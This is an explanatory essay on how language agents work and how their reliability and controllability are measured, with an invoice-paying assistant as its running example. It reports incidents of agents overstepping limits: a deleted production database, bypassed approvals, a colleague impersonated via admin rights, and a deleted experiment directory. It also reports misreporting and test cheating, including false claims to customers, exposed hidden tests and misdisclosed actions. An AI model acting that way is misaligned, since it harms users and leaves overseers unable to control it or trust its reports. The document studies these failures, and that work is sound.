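# Building language agents that can be relied on and controlled, and explaining their decisions

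## What a language agent is and where its decisions are made

A language agent is a language model that a program runs in a loop. The program gives the model a task and a list of tools, runs the tool calls the model writes, and feeds the results back to it as new text. On its own the model only continues text, but through the program it can search a mailbox, edit files or send money.

Coding assistants went through this change early. *Interpreting Agentic Systems* (Zhu, Gandhi and colleagues, 2026) describes how the first ones commented on snippets users pasted in, whereas newer ones such as Anthropic's Claude Code move through a whole codebase, plan a change, edit several files and run the result on the user's machine. People who let software act for them want it to work every time and stop when told to, and they want to know why when it does something odd. Each of these requires knowing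 where in the system an action comes from.

### The loop

The scaffold is everything around the model: the program, the standing instructions, the tool descriptions and the output format. Many recent papers call it the harness. *Agentic Large Language Models*, a textbook by van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), describes an agentic large language model (LLM) as an LLM plus a harness. *What makes a harness a harness* (2026) takes its example from Anthropic's documentation, where Claude Code is the harness and Claude is the model inside it.

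In the usual notation, the agent receives an observation $o_t$ at step $t$ and already has a history $h_t = (o_1, a_1, \ldots, o_{t-1}, a_{t-1})$ of its earlier observations and actions. It uses both to choose an action $a_t$, the environment responds with $o_{t+1}$, and the cycle repeats. *ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) writes this as a policy $\pi(a_t \mid c_t)$, a rule that gives each possible action a probability, where the context $c_t$ is the history plus the latest observation.

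In a working agent the scaffold decides how much of that history the model receives, and the model's output is only a proposal. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Fail*, therefore split the step up. Slightly simplified, with $g$ for the task and $M$ for the model:

$$c_t = \text{Context}(g, h_t, o_t), \qquad y_t \sim M(\cdot \mid c_t), \qquad a_t = \text{Act}(y_t).$$

The scaffold builds the context $c_t$, the model produces a proposal $y_t$, and the scaffold turns the proposal into an action. One call to the model may lead to one action, several, or none. The sign $\sim$ means that $y_t$ is a random draw, so the same context can produce different proposals.

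A made-up office assistant has three tools: `search_mail` searches the company's mailbox, `read_file` returns the text of an attachment, and `pay` sends a bank transfer. A user asks it to pay the latest invoice from a supplier, Harlow Paper.

At the first step, the scaffold joins the standing instructions, the tool descriptions and the request into one text and passes it to the model. The model writes a tool call, `search_mail("Harlow Paper invoice")`. The scaffold recognises the format, runs the search and gets back $o_2$, a list of two emails, one from February with invoice 398 attached and one from March with invoice 417.

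At the second step, the context also contains the first call and the list, and the model writes `read_file("invoice_417.pdf")`. The program returns the file's contents, which include the amount of 1,240 euros, an account number and a payment term of thirty days.

At the third step, the model writes a `pay` call with that amount and account number. Some scaffolds would send the transfer immediately, while others would first ask the user to confirm. If the user declines, the model's output $y_3$ is still a payment call, but the action $a_3$ is not a payment. Either way, the model receives the outcome as $o_4$ and ends with a message to the user. The complete attempt is called a run, and its written record is called the transcript.

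Even in a run this short, the assistant decided and acted at different steps. It chose which invoice to pay at step two, when it matched "latest" to a particular file, and the money moved at step three. The account number came from a document that someone outside the company wrote.

### Where the vocabulary comes from

Much of how people now talk about agents comes from two papers. In one of them, Yao and colleagues (2022) introduced ReAct, short for reasoning and acting, a method that lets the model write free text between its actions. Formally, they enlarged the set of possible actions from $A$ to $A \cup L$, where $L$ is the space of language. An action in $L$, called a "thought", does not affect the environment or return an observation, but it is added to the context and so can influence later steps.

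Yao and colleagues tested ReAct on PaLM-540B, a Google model of the time, with a handful of worked examples in the prompt and no further training. For factual questions, the model could search for a Wikipedia page, look up a string in it, or finish with an answer. ReAct's gains on these questions were modest. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that need more than one article, it answered 27.4% correctly, against 25.7% for the same set-up without thoughts and 29.4% for reasoning without tools. On Fever, a fact-checking set, ReAct scored highest with 60.9%, against 58.9% without thoughts and 56.3% without tools. The large gains came in ALFWorld, a text-based household game, and in a simulated web shop, where they report success rates 34 and 10 percentage points above methods trained on thousands of examples.

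It is less clear why ReAct worked. *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) reports that success on ALFWorld came from how closely the worked examples resembled the task, rather than from interleaving thought and action or from what the thoughts contained. Replacing words in the examples with synonyms was enough to disrupt performance. This criticism applies to prompting with 2022-style examples, and the loop itself is still in use. But Yao and colleagues also promised that people could read the thoughts to learn the basis of an action, and that promise looks weaker if the thoughts were not what produced the success.

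The other paper, *Cognitive Architectures for Language Agents* (2023), describes any language agent by its memory, its action space and its decision procedure. A language model is stateless, so nothing carries over from one call to the next unless the scaffold puts it back in the context. The framework therefore includes a working memory for the current step and long-term stores for past episodes, facts and procedures. Actions are either external, such as making a payment, or internal (reasoning, retrieving from memory and writing to memory). The decision procedure proposes candidate actions, evaluates them, selects one and executes it.

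Most agents skip some of these stages. ReAct takes one reasoning action and then one external action, with no evaluation or selection, and the invoice assistant works the same way. If the assistant drafted three possible payments and scored each against a list of known suppliers, it would have an evaluation stage, and someone would have to choose whether code or the model did the scoring. The framework helps with that choice because it distinguishes between the know-how in the model's weights and the know-how in the agent's code. People can read and extend code, but it breaks in situations the designer did not foresee. Weights handle new situations far better, but people can't simply read them.

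### Two architectures and one action

In this field, "architecture" can mean the arrangement of the scaffold (which tools exist, what goes into the context, and who approves what) or the structure of the neural network inside it. If the assistant paid invoice 398 by mistake, the last line of the transcript would look the same whether the scaffold had cut off the search results after the first email or the model had both emails in its context and picked the wrong one.

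The clearest evidence that the model and the scaffold around it both matter comes from holding one fixed while varying the other. *The Harness Is the Model* (Huyut, 2026) tested four openly available models in five scaffolds each, on 156 customer cases at a simulated bank, under rules that paraphrase EU law. It scored every episode from the tool calls that the program had actually executed. qwen3.8-flash-next handled 93.6% of cases correctly when a second copy of it reviewed each action, but 82.1% when it could reach the bank's manual only through a search tool. deepseek-v4.1-flash stayed between 87.8% and 89.7% across all five scaffolds. The test of whether the scaffold matters more for some models than for others narrowly missed significance ($p = 0.07$), so this contrast is only suggestive.

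Customers may withdraw from a credit agreement within fourteen days, and the agents got this rule wrong about three times in ten in all five scaffolds. They were given calendar dates and miscounted the days, and the reviewer, which was the same model, did not help. In Huyut's first pilot, where the cases stated the number of days and the manual was shorter, every scaffold scored above 97%. The model is weak at counting days, but the failure belongs to the model and scaffold together, because a few lines of code that count days would probably remove most of these errors.

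The scaffold's effect on performance varies widely between studies. On *PolyWorkBench* (2026), a test of long office tasks across languages, Claude Opus 4.8 succeeded on 92.3% of tasks inside Claude Code and 69.8% inside Codex, OpenAI's coding scaffold, while GLM-5.1's success rate varied by less than one point across four scaffolds. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) cites a public leaderboard on which Claude Sonnet 4.5 scores 68% with one scaffold and 34% with another. Those two scaffolds differ in many ways, so the scores do not show which part is responsible for the gap.

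Other evidence suggests that the scaffold matters less. *Beyond Final Scores* (2026) tests agents on long AI research tasks. Three models kept the same ranking in all three scaffold settings, and the best score from three attempts changed by at most 0.035. The average over three attempts changed by up to 0.055, so the scaffold mostly altered how consistent the agent was from run to run. Huyut also cites a six-model study by Gringras in which the scaffold explained only 0.5% of the variance in measured safety, though much of that study used question-answering tests, where a scaffold does less. The effect seems to be real but to depend on the model and the task, so nobody should assume its size for a new agent without measuring it.

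### Inside the network

Nearly all language agents run on a transformer, a type of neural network. It splits its context into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each token a vector, a long list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, often several dozen. Each layer contains attention heads and a feed-forward block. Attention heads move information between tokens. For each token, a head assigns weights to that token and every earlier one, then copies over a mixture of their contents according to those weights. The feed-forward block then transforms each token's updated vector separately.

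Neither part overwrites the vector. Each adds its output to it. Leaving out some rescaling, one layer turns a token's vector $x$ into

$$x' = x + \sum_k \text{head}_k(X), \qquad x'' = x' + \text{FF}(x'),$$

where $X$ stands for the vectors of this token and all earlier ones. The running vector to which every layer adds is the residual stream, and the numbers that the model computes at a given token and layer are its activations. After the last layer the model converts the vector at the final token into a probability for every possible next token. The program draws one, appends it to the text and runs the network again.

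The assistant writes its `pay` call one token at a time, and the choice between `pay` and `read_file` depends on the probabilities at the point where the tool's name begins. Some attention heads presumably then copy the digits of the account number from the invoice text. Heads can only use what is in the context, so if the scaffold has dropped the March email, the network cannot recover it.

Researchers who study these computations use a handful of terms.

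- A linear probe is a simple classifier that learns to read some property off the activations, for instance whether the next tool call will be a payment.
- Activation patching means copying an activation from one run of the model into another and checking whether the output changes.
- Steering means adding a vector to the activations while the model runs, in order to change its behaviour.
- A feature is a pattern in the activations that stands for something recognisable, such as an overdue bill.
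- A circuit is a small set of connected heads and feed-forward parts that together produce a behaviour.

### Three questions about one decision

Suppose the assistant has paid 1,240 euros into the wrong account. An investigator could ask what the assistant did, which step or input led it to do so, and which computation determined that action. Each question needs different evidence, and answering one may not answer the others.

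The log of executed tool calls shows what the agent did, and the agent's closing message is a poor substitute for it. In an exploratory analysis, Huyut found that in 26% of the rule violations, the agent told the customer it had not taken the action it had just carried out. A reviewer who saw only the conversation would have recorded these cases as correct refusals.

To find the step or input that led to the payment, one has to go back through the run. The file may have contained a fraudulent account number, or the search may have returned a forged email ahead of the real one. One can check by changing only the suspected step or input, running the agent again and comparing the results. This is easy with three steps. Zhu and colleagues point out that in longer runs a small early error can spread through every later task that depends on it. They also note that most existing explanation methods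 come from work on models that make a single prediction from a single input.

The computation that determined the payment took place in the network's activations as the model wrote the call. The model may have represented the mismatch with the supplier's usual account and paid anyway, or its activations may not have represented the mismatch. The transcript could be identical in both cases, but the repair would differ, because a monitor reading the activations could detect the mismatch only in the first case.

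### Reliability, robustness and controllability

Reliability is how consistently an agent succeeds on repeated attempts at the same or a similar task. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026) argue in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* that a claim of reliability is meaningful only with a definition of failure, a description of the operating conditions, and evidence. Their definition of failure includes unauthorised actions as well as wrong results, so an assistant that pays the right invoice without a required approval has failed. When the prompt, the model or a tool changes, the parts it affects need testing again because the earlier evidence for them is out of date.

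Robustness is how well behaviour holds up when the inputs are different, noisy or hostile. Usage of the term varies. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) counts robustness as one of four parts of reliability, alongside consistency, predictability and safety, and leaves out deliberate attacks. Keeping robustness separate from reliability makes some failures easier to describe. An assistant might pay the right invoice a hundred times out of a hundred while all suppliers write dates as day, month, year, and then pick the wrong "latest" invoice when the first American one arrives. That assistant was reliable under its old conditions but not robust. Rabanser and colleagues found a milder problem in their tests. Most models coped well with tool errors that the researchers injected, but many did worse when the same instruction was worded differently.

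Controllability is how far people can effectively set, limit, correct or stop what an agent does. Li, Feng and Sun (2026), in *Position*, define a controllable system as one that explicit signals can reliably interrupt, override, redirect and constrain while it runs, and that loses none of its ordinary usefulness when no such signal is present. Under the principle of interruptibility in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), operators can also reverse an agent's actions, and the agent cannot tamper with the means of stopping it.

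A reliable agent is not necessarily controllable. Suppose an invoice assistant never makes mistakes but reads new messages only after a run has finished. A user who learns halfway through the run that the supplier has gone bankrupt cannot stop the payment. An agent can also be unreliable but fully under control. An assistant that picks the wrong invoice one time in five is an example, if the program it runs in holds every transfer until a person approves it, though such an assistant is probably not worth using.

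In July 2025, a coding agent from the company Replit deleted a customer's production database during a freeze on all changes. Rabanser and colleagues list this as a reliability failure, along with a purchase that OpenAI's web-browsing agent, Operator, made without the user's confirmation. A single incident is weak evidence of how often an agent fails, but the Replit case does show a lack of control. The instructions forbade the deletion, but the model proposed it anyway, and since the command ran, nothing in the scaffold can have blocked it.

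*When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) includes that deletion among 695 documented incidents and attributes what people can see, stop and undo largely to how the agent is set up. In another of its cases, Amazon's agent Kiro was assigned to fix a bug. It inherited an engineer's elevated access, bypassed the rule that two people must approve a change, and took a cloud service in mainland China offline for about thirteen hours. With ordinary access, the same model could have proposed the same change, but the change would have had to wait for approval.

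## Measuring reliability and controllability

To test the invoice assistant, someone first has to write down what counts as a good run. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes a task as $S = (G, I, \mathcal{A}, B)$, where $G$ is the goal, $I$ the conditions that must stay true throughout, $\mathcal{A}$ the set of actions the agent may take, and $B$ its budget of time, money or steps. For the assistant, $G$ might be that Harlow Paper has received the amount on its latest invoice. $I$ would include the rule that the company never pays the same invoice twice, and $\mathcal{A}$ would exclude transfers to accounts the company has not used before.

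The agent can then succeed either by reaching the goal without leaving $\mathcal{A}$ or breaking $I$ or, if the specification permits, by stopping early and handing the case to a person. For example, the agent should stop when an invoice has an unfamiliar account number, but a test that checks only whether the money arrived would count that as a failure.

A tester who checks only the goal can also miss damage. In one run that Wang and colleagues describe, an agent in a simulated software company had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find some code. The agent used its administrator rights in the company chat to rename its own account "Alex Turner". It then sent the question to somebody else and reported for 81 turns that it was waiting for a reply. A tester who looked only at $G$ would record an unfinished task and miss the altered account.

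These four parts do not cover corrections. For a controllable agent, the specification should also state who may change or cancel the task during a run, how soon the change must take effect, and what the agent should leave behind. For example, the assistant's specification might require that "stop" from the user block every transfer the bank has not yet received.

### How errors accumulate

Suppose a task takes $n$ steps, each step succeeds with probability $p$ regardless of what came before, and a single wrong step ruins the run. Two steps both succeed with probability $p \times p$, three with $p^3$, and the whole run with

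$$P(\text{success}) = p^n.$$

If each step succeeds 99% of the time, a run of 100 steps succeeds with probability $0.99^{100} \approx 0.37$. For 90% of such runs to succeed, the success rate per step has to be $0.9^{1/100} \approx 0.999$, or about one error in a thousand steps instead of one in a hundred.

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun et al., 2025) solves the same formula for length. If an agent gets each step right with probability $p$, its success rate falls to $s$ after about $\ln s / \ln p$ steps. An agent with $p = 0.99$ completes half of its runs at 69 steps, and one with $p = 0.999$ completes half at 693. Raising accuracy from 99% to 99.9% therefore lets an agent complete tasks ten times as long at the same success rate, even though the improvement looks small on a test of single steps.

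Real agents violate both assumptions behind the formula. They repair some of their mistakes, which makes $p^n$ too low. One mistake can also make the next more likely, which makes $p^n$ too high if $p$ is estimated from the early steps of a run.

### Recovery, and errors that breed errors

*Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) provides the largest body of evidence on recovery from mistakes. It covers 2,518 runs in software engineering, computer use and science, in which human annotators had marked the first mistake. Agents still solved the task in 30.5% of these runs, and they never detected the mistake in 38.5%.

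Recovery at roughly that rate helps less than one might hope. If an agent with a 1% error rate repaired three errors in ten and nothing else changed, it would finish about half of its 100-step runs instead of 37%. (This is only a rough translation, since Rahman and colleagues counted rescued runs, not repaired errors.)

Whether an agent recovers from a mistake seems to depend heavily on feedback from the environment. In the same data, software agents often failed to notice their mistakes but recovered anyway because they got rich feedback. Computer-use agents noticed more of their mistakes but stayed stuck. *ASIWorld* (2026), which tests agents in a survival sandbox, reports a similar result. Most of its agents eventually got past explicit errors, often by trial and error, but they left out details and final steps when no error message prompted them. Small models may recover less often. In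 *ReflectPO* (2026), agents running on Qwen3-8B recovered from about 19% of their erroneous steps, according to another language model that judged the transcripts.

Agents sometimes fail even when they have information that could reveal their error. In 72% of the 95 failed runs that Wang and colleagues examined, something in the transcript contradicted the error before the run failed, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. These annotations also came from a language model, and because the sample included only failed runs, it cannot show how often agents do use such evidence.

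Rahman and colleagues found that a step was 11 to 14 times more likely to be wrong if the previous step was wrong. This finding is observational and does not show that one error causes the next, since a difficult stretch of a task will also produce a cluster of wrong steps.

Sinha and colleagues tested whether models that get a single step right can stay accurate over many steps. They gave models a dictionary that paired words with numbers, then showed them one word per turn and asked for a running total of the numbers. The task needs no planning or outside knowledge, and nearly all the models got the first step right almost every time. Yet without written-out reasoning, even the best model in this part of the study, Qwen3-32B, made at least one mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs.

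The researchers then rewrote the model's earlier answers so that a chosen share were wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. Even with a perfect history, accuracy was somewhat below its starting value, so length alone does some harm. Accuracy fell further as the share of wrong answers rose. Very large models lost almost no accuracy over a long, correct history, but they too got worse when it contained errors. Sinha and colleagues call this effect of earlier errors self-conditioning. Their explanation is that a model trained to continue text plausibly will continue an error-filled text with more errors.

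Qwen3 models that reason before answering did not show the effect, even when every earlier answer in the history was wrong. Limiting the context to the most recent turns helped the other models, though this only works if the task doesn't depend on older turns. Content other than errors can also do harm. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) finds that inserted blocks of text disrupt a counter the model keeps from step to step far more than they disrupt its handling of the current item.

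Most current agents reason before they act, so self-conditioning in this narrow sense may matter less for them. But an agent can carry a mistake forward in other ways. If the assistant has saved the wrong account number to a file, even careful reasoning at the next step will start from that number.

### Succeeding every time

An average success rate of 80% can describe very different agents. One invoice assistant might have an 80% chance of handling any invoice correctly, independently each time. Another might always handle domestic invoices correctly and always fail on foreign ones, which make up a fifth of the total. Running each task once would not distinguish the two.

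The measure pass^k does. It is the probability that all $k$ runs of the same task succeed, averaged over tasks:

$$\text{pass}^k = \mathbb{E}[p_i^k],$$

where $p_i$ is the success rate on task $i$. For eight runs, the first assistant scores $0.8^8 \approx 0.17$ and the second scores 0.80. In practice nobody knows $p_i$, so testers run each task $n$ times, count the successes $y$, and compute $\binom{y}{k} / \binom{n}{k}$, the share of all groups of $k$ runs that contain only successes. Four successes in five runs give six all-success pairs out of ten, so the estimate of pass^2 for that task is 0.6.

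A similar-looking measure, pass@k, is the probability that at least one of $k$ runs succeeds. For the first assistant, it is above 0.999 with eight runs. It suits a programmer who can test eight attempts and keep one that works, but it is the wrong measure for payments, where every attempt moves money.

Actual agents fall between the two imaginary assistants. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) cites an analysis of repeated runs in which all attempts at a task had the same outcome 83% of the time, compared with the roughly 60% expected if runs were independent. Much of the unreliability therefore comes from particular tasks. A company that can recognise those tasks in advance can send them to a person.

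### Time horizons

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures an agent by the length of task it can complete. Its researchers record how long skilled people need for each task, fit a curve of the agent's success rate against that time, and find the task length at which the curve crosses 50%, called the 50% time horizon. An agent with a 50% time horizon of two hours succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person two hours, however long the agent itself takes.

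METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) found that the 80% horizon was four to six times shorter than the 50% horizon. METR had too few tasks to measure a 95% horizon with confidence, and someone who wants to automate payments would care about the horizon at an even higher success rate.

If an agent had the same chance $p$ of getting each of $n$ steps right, it would complete the task with probability $p^n$, and the gap between its 50% and 80% horizons would be smaller. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), Toby Ord proposed that an agent has a constant risk of failure for each minute the task would take a human, which makes the 50% horizon a half-life. The 80% horizon would then be $\ln 0.8 / \ln 0.5 \approx 0.32$ times as long, or about a third. In 2026, Ord concluded instead that the risk falls as a task goes on.

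Zhao argues that horizon curves cannot support that conclusion. Suppose every task has a constant risk of failure per minute, but the risk is high for some tasks and low for others. Among long tasks, nearly all the successes will come from the low-risk kind, so the combined curve flattens as it would if agents became safer with time. Zhao's reanalysis of METR's repeated runs found no model with clear evidence of falling risk. It found signs of rising risk for some leading models, but only under assumptions that cannot be tested with the data, and in METR's newer release the result depended on how the human completion times were obtained. It is still unclear whether agents become more or less error-prone as a task proceeds.

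The scoring of a run can matter even more than the choice of threshold. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it detected more cheating than in any public model it had run in the same scaffold. In one task the model packed code into its intermediate submissions to expose hidden tests, and in another it extracted hidden source code that spelled out the expected answer. The 50% horizon depended on what METR did with such runs:

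| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | not given |

METR does not regard any of these as a robust measurement. If the ratio from 2025 still held, the first figure would imply an 80% horizon of roughly two to three hours, but that is an extrapolation. Under the specification above, success in the last row requires only that the agent reach $G$, while success in the first also requires it to stay within $\mathcal{A}$. Any time horizon quoted for this model therefore depends on which criterion is used.

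### Separate scores for separate failures

Rabanser and colleagues built twelve metrics from their four parts of reliability and applied them to 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026. They tested the agents on GAIA, a set of 165 general assistant tasks, and on 26 airline customer-service tasks from the τ-bench benchmark. Each agent attempted each task five times.

| Part | Test | Newer models compared with older ones |
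|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Repeat the task; compare outcomes, actions and cost | Little improvement |
| Robustness | Inject tool faults, change data formats, reword instructions | Mostly high for faults and formats; modest gains for rewording |
| Predictability | Ask the agent for its confidence; compare with the result | Better calibrated; mixed at telling successes from failures |
| Safety | Have a language model look for broken limits and rate the harm | Fewer violations |

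Accuracy rose a good deal over those 24 months. Overall reliability rose moderately on τ-bench and barely at all on GAIA.

The outcome consistency score for a task is $(2\hat{p} - 1)^2$, where $\hat{p}$ is the share of runs that succeeded. It equals 1 if all five runs have the same outcome and drops towards 0 as the outcomes approach an even split. An agent that succeeds four times in five gets only 0.36. An agent that always fails gets 1, because the metric deliberately leaves out ability. This may partly explain the odd finding that smaller models were often as consistent as larger ones or more so. Rabanser and colleagues suggest another reason, that larger models have more ways to solve a task and so vary more from run to run.

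Predictability depends on both how well an agent's confidence matches its success rate and how well that confidence separates its successes from its failures. An agent that reports 80% confidence on every task and succeeds on 80% of them is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence is useless for deciding which results to check because it is the same for all of them. Newer models are better calibrated, but on GAIA they have hardly improved at telling their successes from their failures, and some of the most recent have got worse.

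Safety is kept out of the overall score because averaging it with other measures would hide rare catastrophes. An agent that causes a catastrophe in 1% of its runs and behaves perfectly in the rest would score 0.99 on safety. Pan and colleagues also note that most agent failures are harmless while a few are catastrophic. They add recoverability and governability to the list of properties for agents that act on outside systems or keep memories.

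The study used only one scaffold per benchmark, and its τ-bench part is small because 24 of the original 50 airline tasks contained errors. Those errors had distorted the results, because an agent that confidently solved a task looked overconfident if the answer key was wrong. Despite these limits, consistency lagged behind accuracy on both benchmarks.

### Testing whether people stay in control

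One of the twelve metrics directly measures controllability, as the share of tasks on which an agent breaks none of its limits. On τ-bench these limits required the agent to verify the customer's identity, charge the correct amount, make no unauthorised changes and resist attempts to get round the rules. Wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation for every model.

Testing whether an agent respects a limit is informative only if breaking the limit would help it complete its task. Rahman and colleagues describe an agent that ran out of disk space while building a project and cleared the largest directory it could find, which held the only copy of a long-running experiment. The benchmark scored the run as solved. A tester of the invoice assistant could create similar pressure by making the account-verification tool fail just before a payment is due. The test also needs a matching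 case in which the payment is allowed, because otherwise an assistant that refuses everything would get a perfect score. The tester should judge the result by the tool calls the assistant executed, not by its closing message. Benchmarks for prompt injection add an attacker, who creates the pressure by planting instructions in an email or a web page.

None of the twelve metrics involves a new instruction in the middle of a run. To test that, one could start the assistant on invoice 417 and, after it has read the file, send the message "pay 398 instead". One would then count the runs in which a later action conflicts with the correction, and how many such actions the assistant takes before the correction takes effect. The timing should vary, because a correction may be easy to follow at step two and hard at step sixty, when the context is full of work towards the old goal. The results can be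 compared with runs that had the right instruction from the start. Runs without any correction show whether the agent has become so ready to change course that it no longer finishes ordinary work.

The program running an agent can stop it by ending the loop, without going through the model. Tests still need to cover everything outside the loop, such as a transfer already on its way or a script the agent started in the background. A tester would send the stop signal at random moments, count the actions that still go through, and inspect the accounts and files.

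Wang and colleagues warn that in current frameworks, an agent restarted from an earlier point can repeat actions it has already carried out, including payments. They judged that restoring the agent's own state would have been enough in only 35 of their 95 failed runs. In another 56, the fault lay in a plan or policy that the restored agent would have followed again.

Passing a few such tests is weak evidence that an agent reliably obeys stop signals. An agent that ignores 3% of them would still pass 100 independent tests in a row about 5% of the time, by the $p^n$ formula ($0.97^{100} \approx 0.05$).

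Concerns about these properties have led at least one developer to hold back a product. On 28 September 2026, OpenAI said that it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model tended to go beyond its authorised tasks without checking back, and that in some tests it did not accurately disclose what it had done. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* adds that it sometimes turned to external tools or services even when this could be unsafe. Both accounts are based on a Wall Street Journal report and describe kinds of behaviour without giving rates, so the size of the problem is unclear.

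The same model, GPT-6.1 Astra, had improved in a way users want, as it was less prone to giving up when a task gets hard, which OpenAI calls "model laziness". Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the Journal that it is still difficult to keep an agent within its permitted scope while letting it push through obstacles. An agent that looks for a way round every obstacle will finish more tasks, but it will also try to get round obstacles that were put there on purpose. A benchmark that counted only finished tasks would probably have shown the model as an improvement.

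## Dividing decisions between fixed code and the model

If an agent is likely to work around obstacles, a programmer can make some of its decisions in advance, in code, and leave the rest to the model. Designs differ in how much they leave to the model.

### Who picks the next step

Write $\mathcal{A}(s)$ for the set of actions the program will accept when the task is in state $s$.

In a fixed workflow, this set has one member at every step. The programmer writes the order of the steps as ordinary code, and the model only supplies content, such as the amount on an invoice. *Learning to Construct Practical Agentic Systems* (Kumar, Lei and colleagues, 2026) builds such workflows partly from "pseudo-tools". The rest of the program uses a pseudo-tool like any other tool, but the pseudo-tool calls a language model on a small part of the context. For example, a call that extracts an amount from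 an invoice does not receive the rest of the mailbox.

In a state machine, $\mathcal{A}(s)$ usually contains a few actions, and the model chooses among them. After a search, for example, the assistant may open a file or search again, but the program will not let it make a payment.

In a plan-first design, the model writes out every step before it sees any results, and a program then carries out the plan. The plan can contain branches, but only for situations the model anticipated when writing it. An email that the agent reads later therefore can't add a step, and CaMeL, a defence against prompt injection, relies on this. But the plan can go out of date, which *Architectures for Building Agentic AI* (Nowaczyk, 2025) lists among the typical failures of systems that plan ahead.

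In a free loop such as ReAct, $\mathcal{A}(s)$ is the full list of tools at every step, and the model also decides when it has finished. *Benchmarking LLM-based agents for single-cell omics analysis* (2025) compares such a loop with a design that has explicit flow control. The researchers could not limit how often the looping agent revised its work, so they capped the whole run at 50 iterations.

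A programmer needs some way to choose among so many possible designs. *Cognitive Models and AI Algorithms Provide Templates for Designing Language Agents* (Liu, Arumugam and colleagues, 2026) recommends borrowing from procedures that cognitive scientists and computer scientists have already worked out. It defines an agent template as a directed graph without cycles, $\mathcal{G} = (\mathcal{V}, \mathcal{E})$. Each vertex in $\mathcal{V}$ is a module, either a model or a tool, that turns text into text, and each edge in $\mathcal{E}$ passes one module's output to another. A module runs after all the modules that feed it have finished.

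Liu and colleagues give the example of the Modular Agentic Planner, whose six modules follow functions that neuroscientists attribute to the prefrontal cortex. The modules break the task down, propose actions, watch for errors, predict what an action would lead to, evaluate the result and coordinate the rest. Liu and colleagues argue that such templates make agents easier to interpret, and the division of labour does let a developer see which module produced a bad proposal. But a module named "monitor" is still a call to a language model, and the graph does not guarantee that it catches errors.

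### The invoice task in two designs

Suppose a state machine runs the invoice assistant. In the *searching* state, the assistant may search the mailbox or open a file. Opening a file moves it to *reading*, where it may also propose a payment. Code then checks the account number against the company's list of suppliers and prompts the user to approve the payment. If the user approves, the program accepts only the `pay` call the user just saw. After that, the assistant can only write its closing message. It may hand the case to a person at any point before the payment.

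The free loop in this comparison has the same three tools and no added checks.

| Wrong action | State machine | Free loop |
|---|---|---|
| Delete an email | Impossible, as no tool does it | Impossible, as no tool does it |
| Pay before opening an invoice | Impossible | Possible |
| Pay without approval | Impossible | Possible |
| Pay twice in one run | Impossible | Possible |
| Pay invoice 398 instead of 417 | Possible if the user misses it | Possible |
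| Misstate in the closing message what it paid | Possible unless code writes the message | Possible |

Everything in the middle column depends on the code being right and applies only within a single run. If the program crashes after the transfer and restarts in *searching*, it could pay the same invoice twice, so the list of paid invoices has to be stored outside the run.

Suppose Harlow Paper sends a credit note that cancels part of invoice 417. The state machine has no state for credit notes, so it can only pass the case to a person. An assistant in the free loop might read both documents and pay the difference, but it could also pay the full amount or pay the credit note as if it were a bill. The free loop is worth its risks only if such cases are common and the model usually handles them well.

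### Fixed procedures compared with free loops

An early test of enforced procedure used story games. In *Procedural Adherence and Interpretability Through Neuro-Symbolic Generative Agents*, Rothkopf, Zeng and Santolucito (2024) used a formal logic to write rules for the order of events. A program turned the rules into an automaton, a state machine whose choices provably follow them. At each turn, GPT-4 answered yes-or-no questions about the last passage, such as whether the player was in a cave. The automaton used the answers to select an instruction for the next passage, which GPT-4 then wrote. For comparison, GPT-4 was also given the rules in English and had to keep track of them itself.

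The researchers played 75 games of 20 turns for each set of rules and each design. One violation made the whole game a failure.

| Rules | Games without a violation, with automaton | GPT-4 alone |
|---|---|---|
| No cave before a town and a market | 96.0% | 86.6% |
| The same, and the story starts in a forest | 96.0% | 89.3% |
| No cave before a town and a market; after three safe choices, a player in a cave must go to a town | 98.7% | 14.7% |
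| All of these | 97.3% | 16.0% |

The automaton was built so that it could only choose permitted instructions. The remaining failures came from GPT-4, which sometimes wrote a scene that did not match the instruction. The design therefore guarantees the order of the instructions, but not the text GPT-4 writes in response. The automaton also relies on GPT-4's yes-or-no answers, so a wrong answer could send it down the wrong branch even when it followed its rules. The invoice assistant should therefore get the answer to "has the user approved this?" from a database rather than the model.

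Most of the large gap in the lower rows comes from counting errors. On its own, GPT-4 lost track of the safe choices in 101 of its 300 games and broke the other rules in 43. A plain counter in code might have closed much of the gap without any formal logic, and newer models would probably count to three more reliably. The logic is also useful when several people write the rules. If two requirements contradict each other, the program reports that no automaton can satisfy both, whereas a language model may produce an output anyway.

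Kumar and colleagues made a broader and more recent comparison. They built fixed workflows by hand for 19 tasks in fields such as finance, medicine and planning, then gave the same tools and pseudo-tools to a ReAct loop, running both on DeepSeek-V3.1. The workflows scored 0.64 on average and the loop 0.56, and 100 tasks cost $0.70 with the workflows and $1.66 with the loop. The workflows did much better on questions about financial reports (0.75 against 0.32) and on tax calculations (0.50 against 0.15). The loop did better on seven tasks, by nine points at most, including retail customer service, perhaps because such conversations are hard to script.

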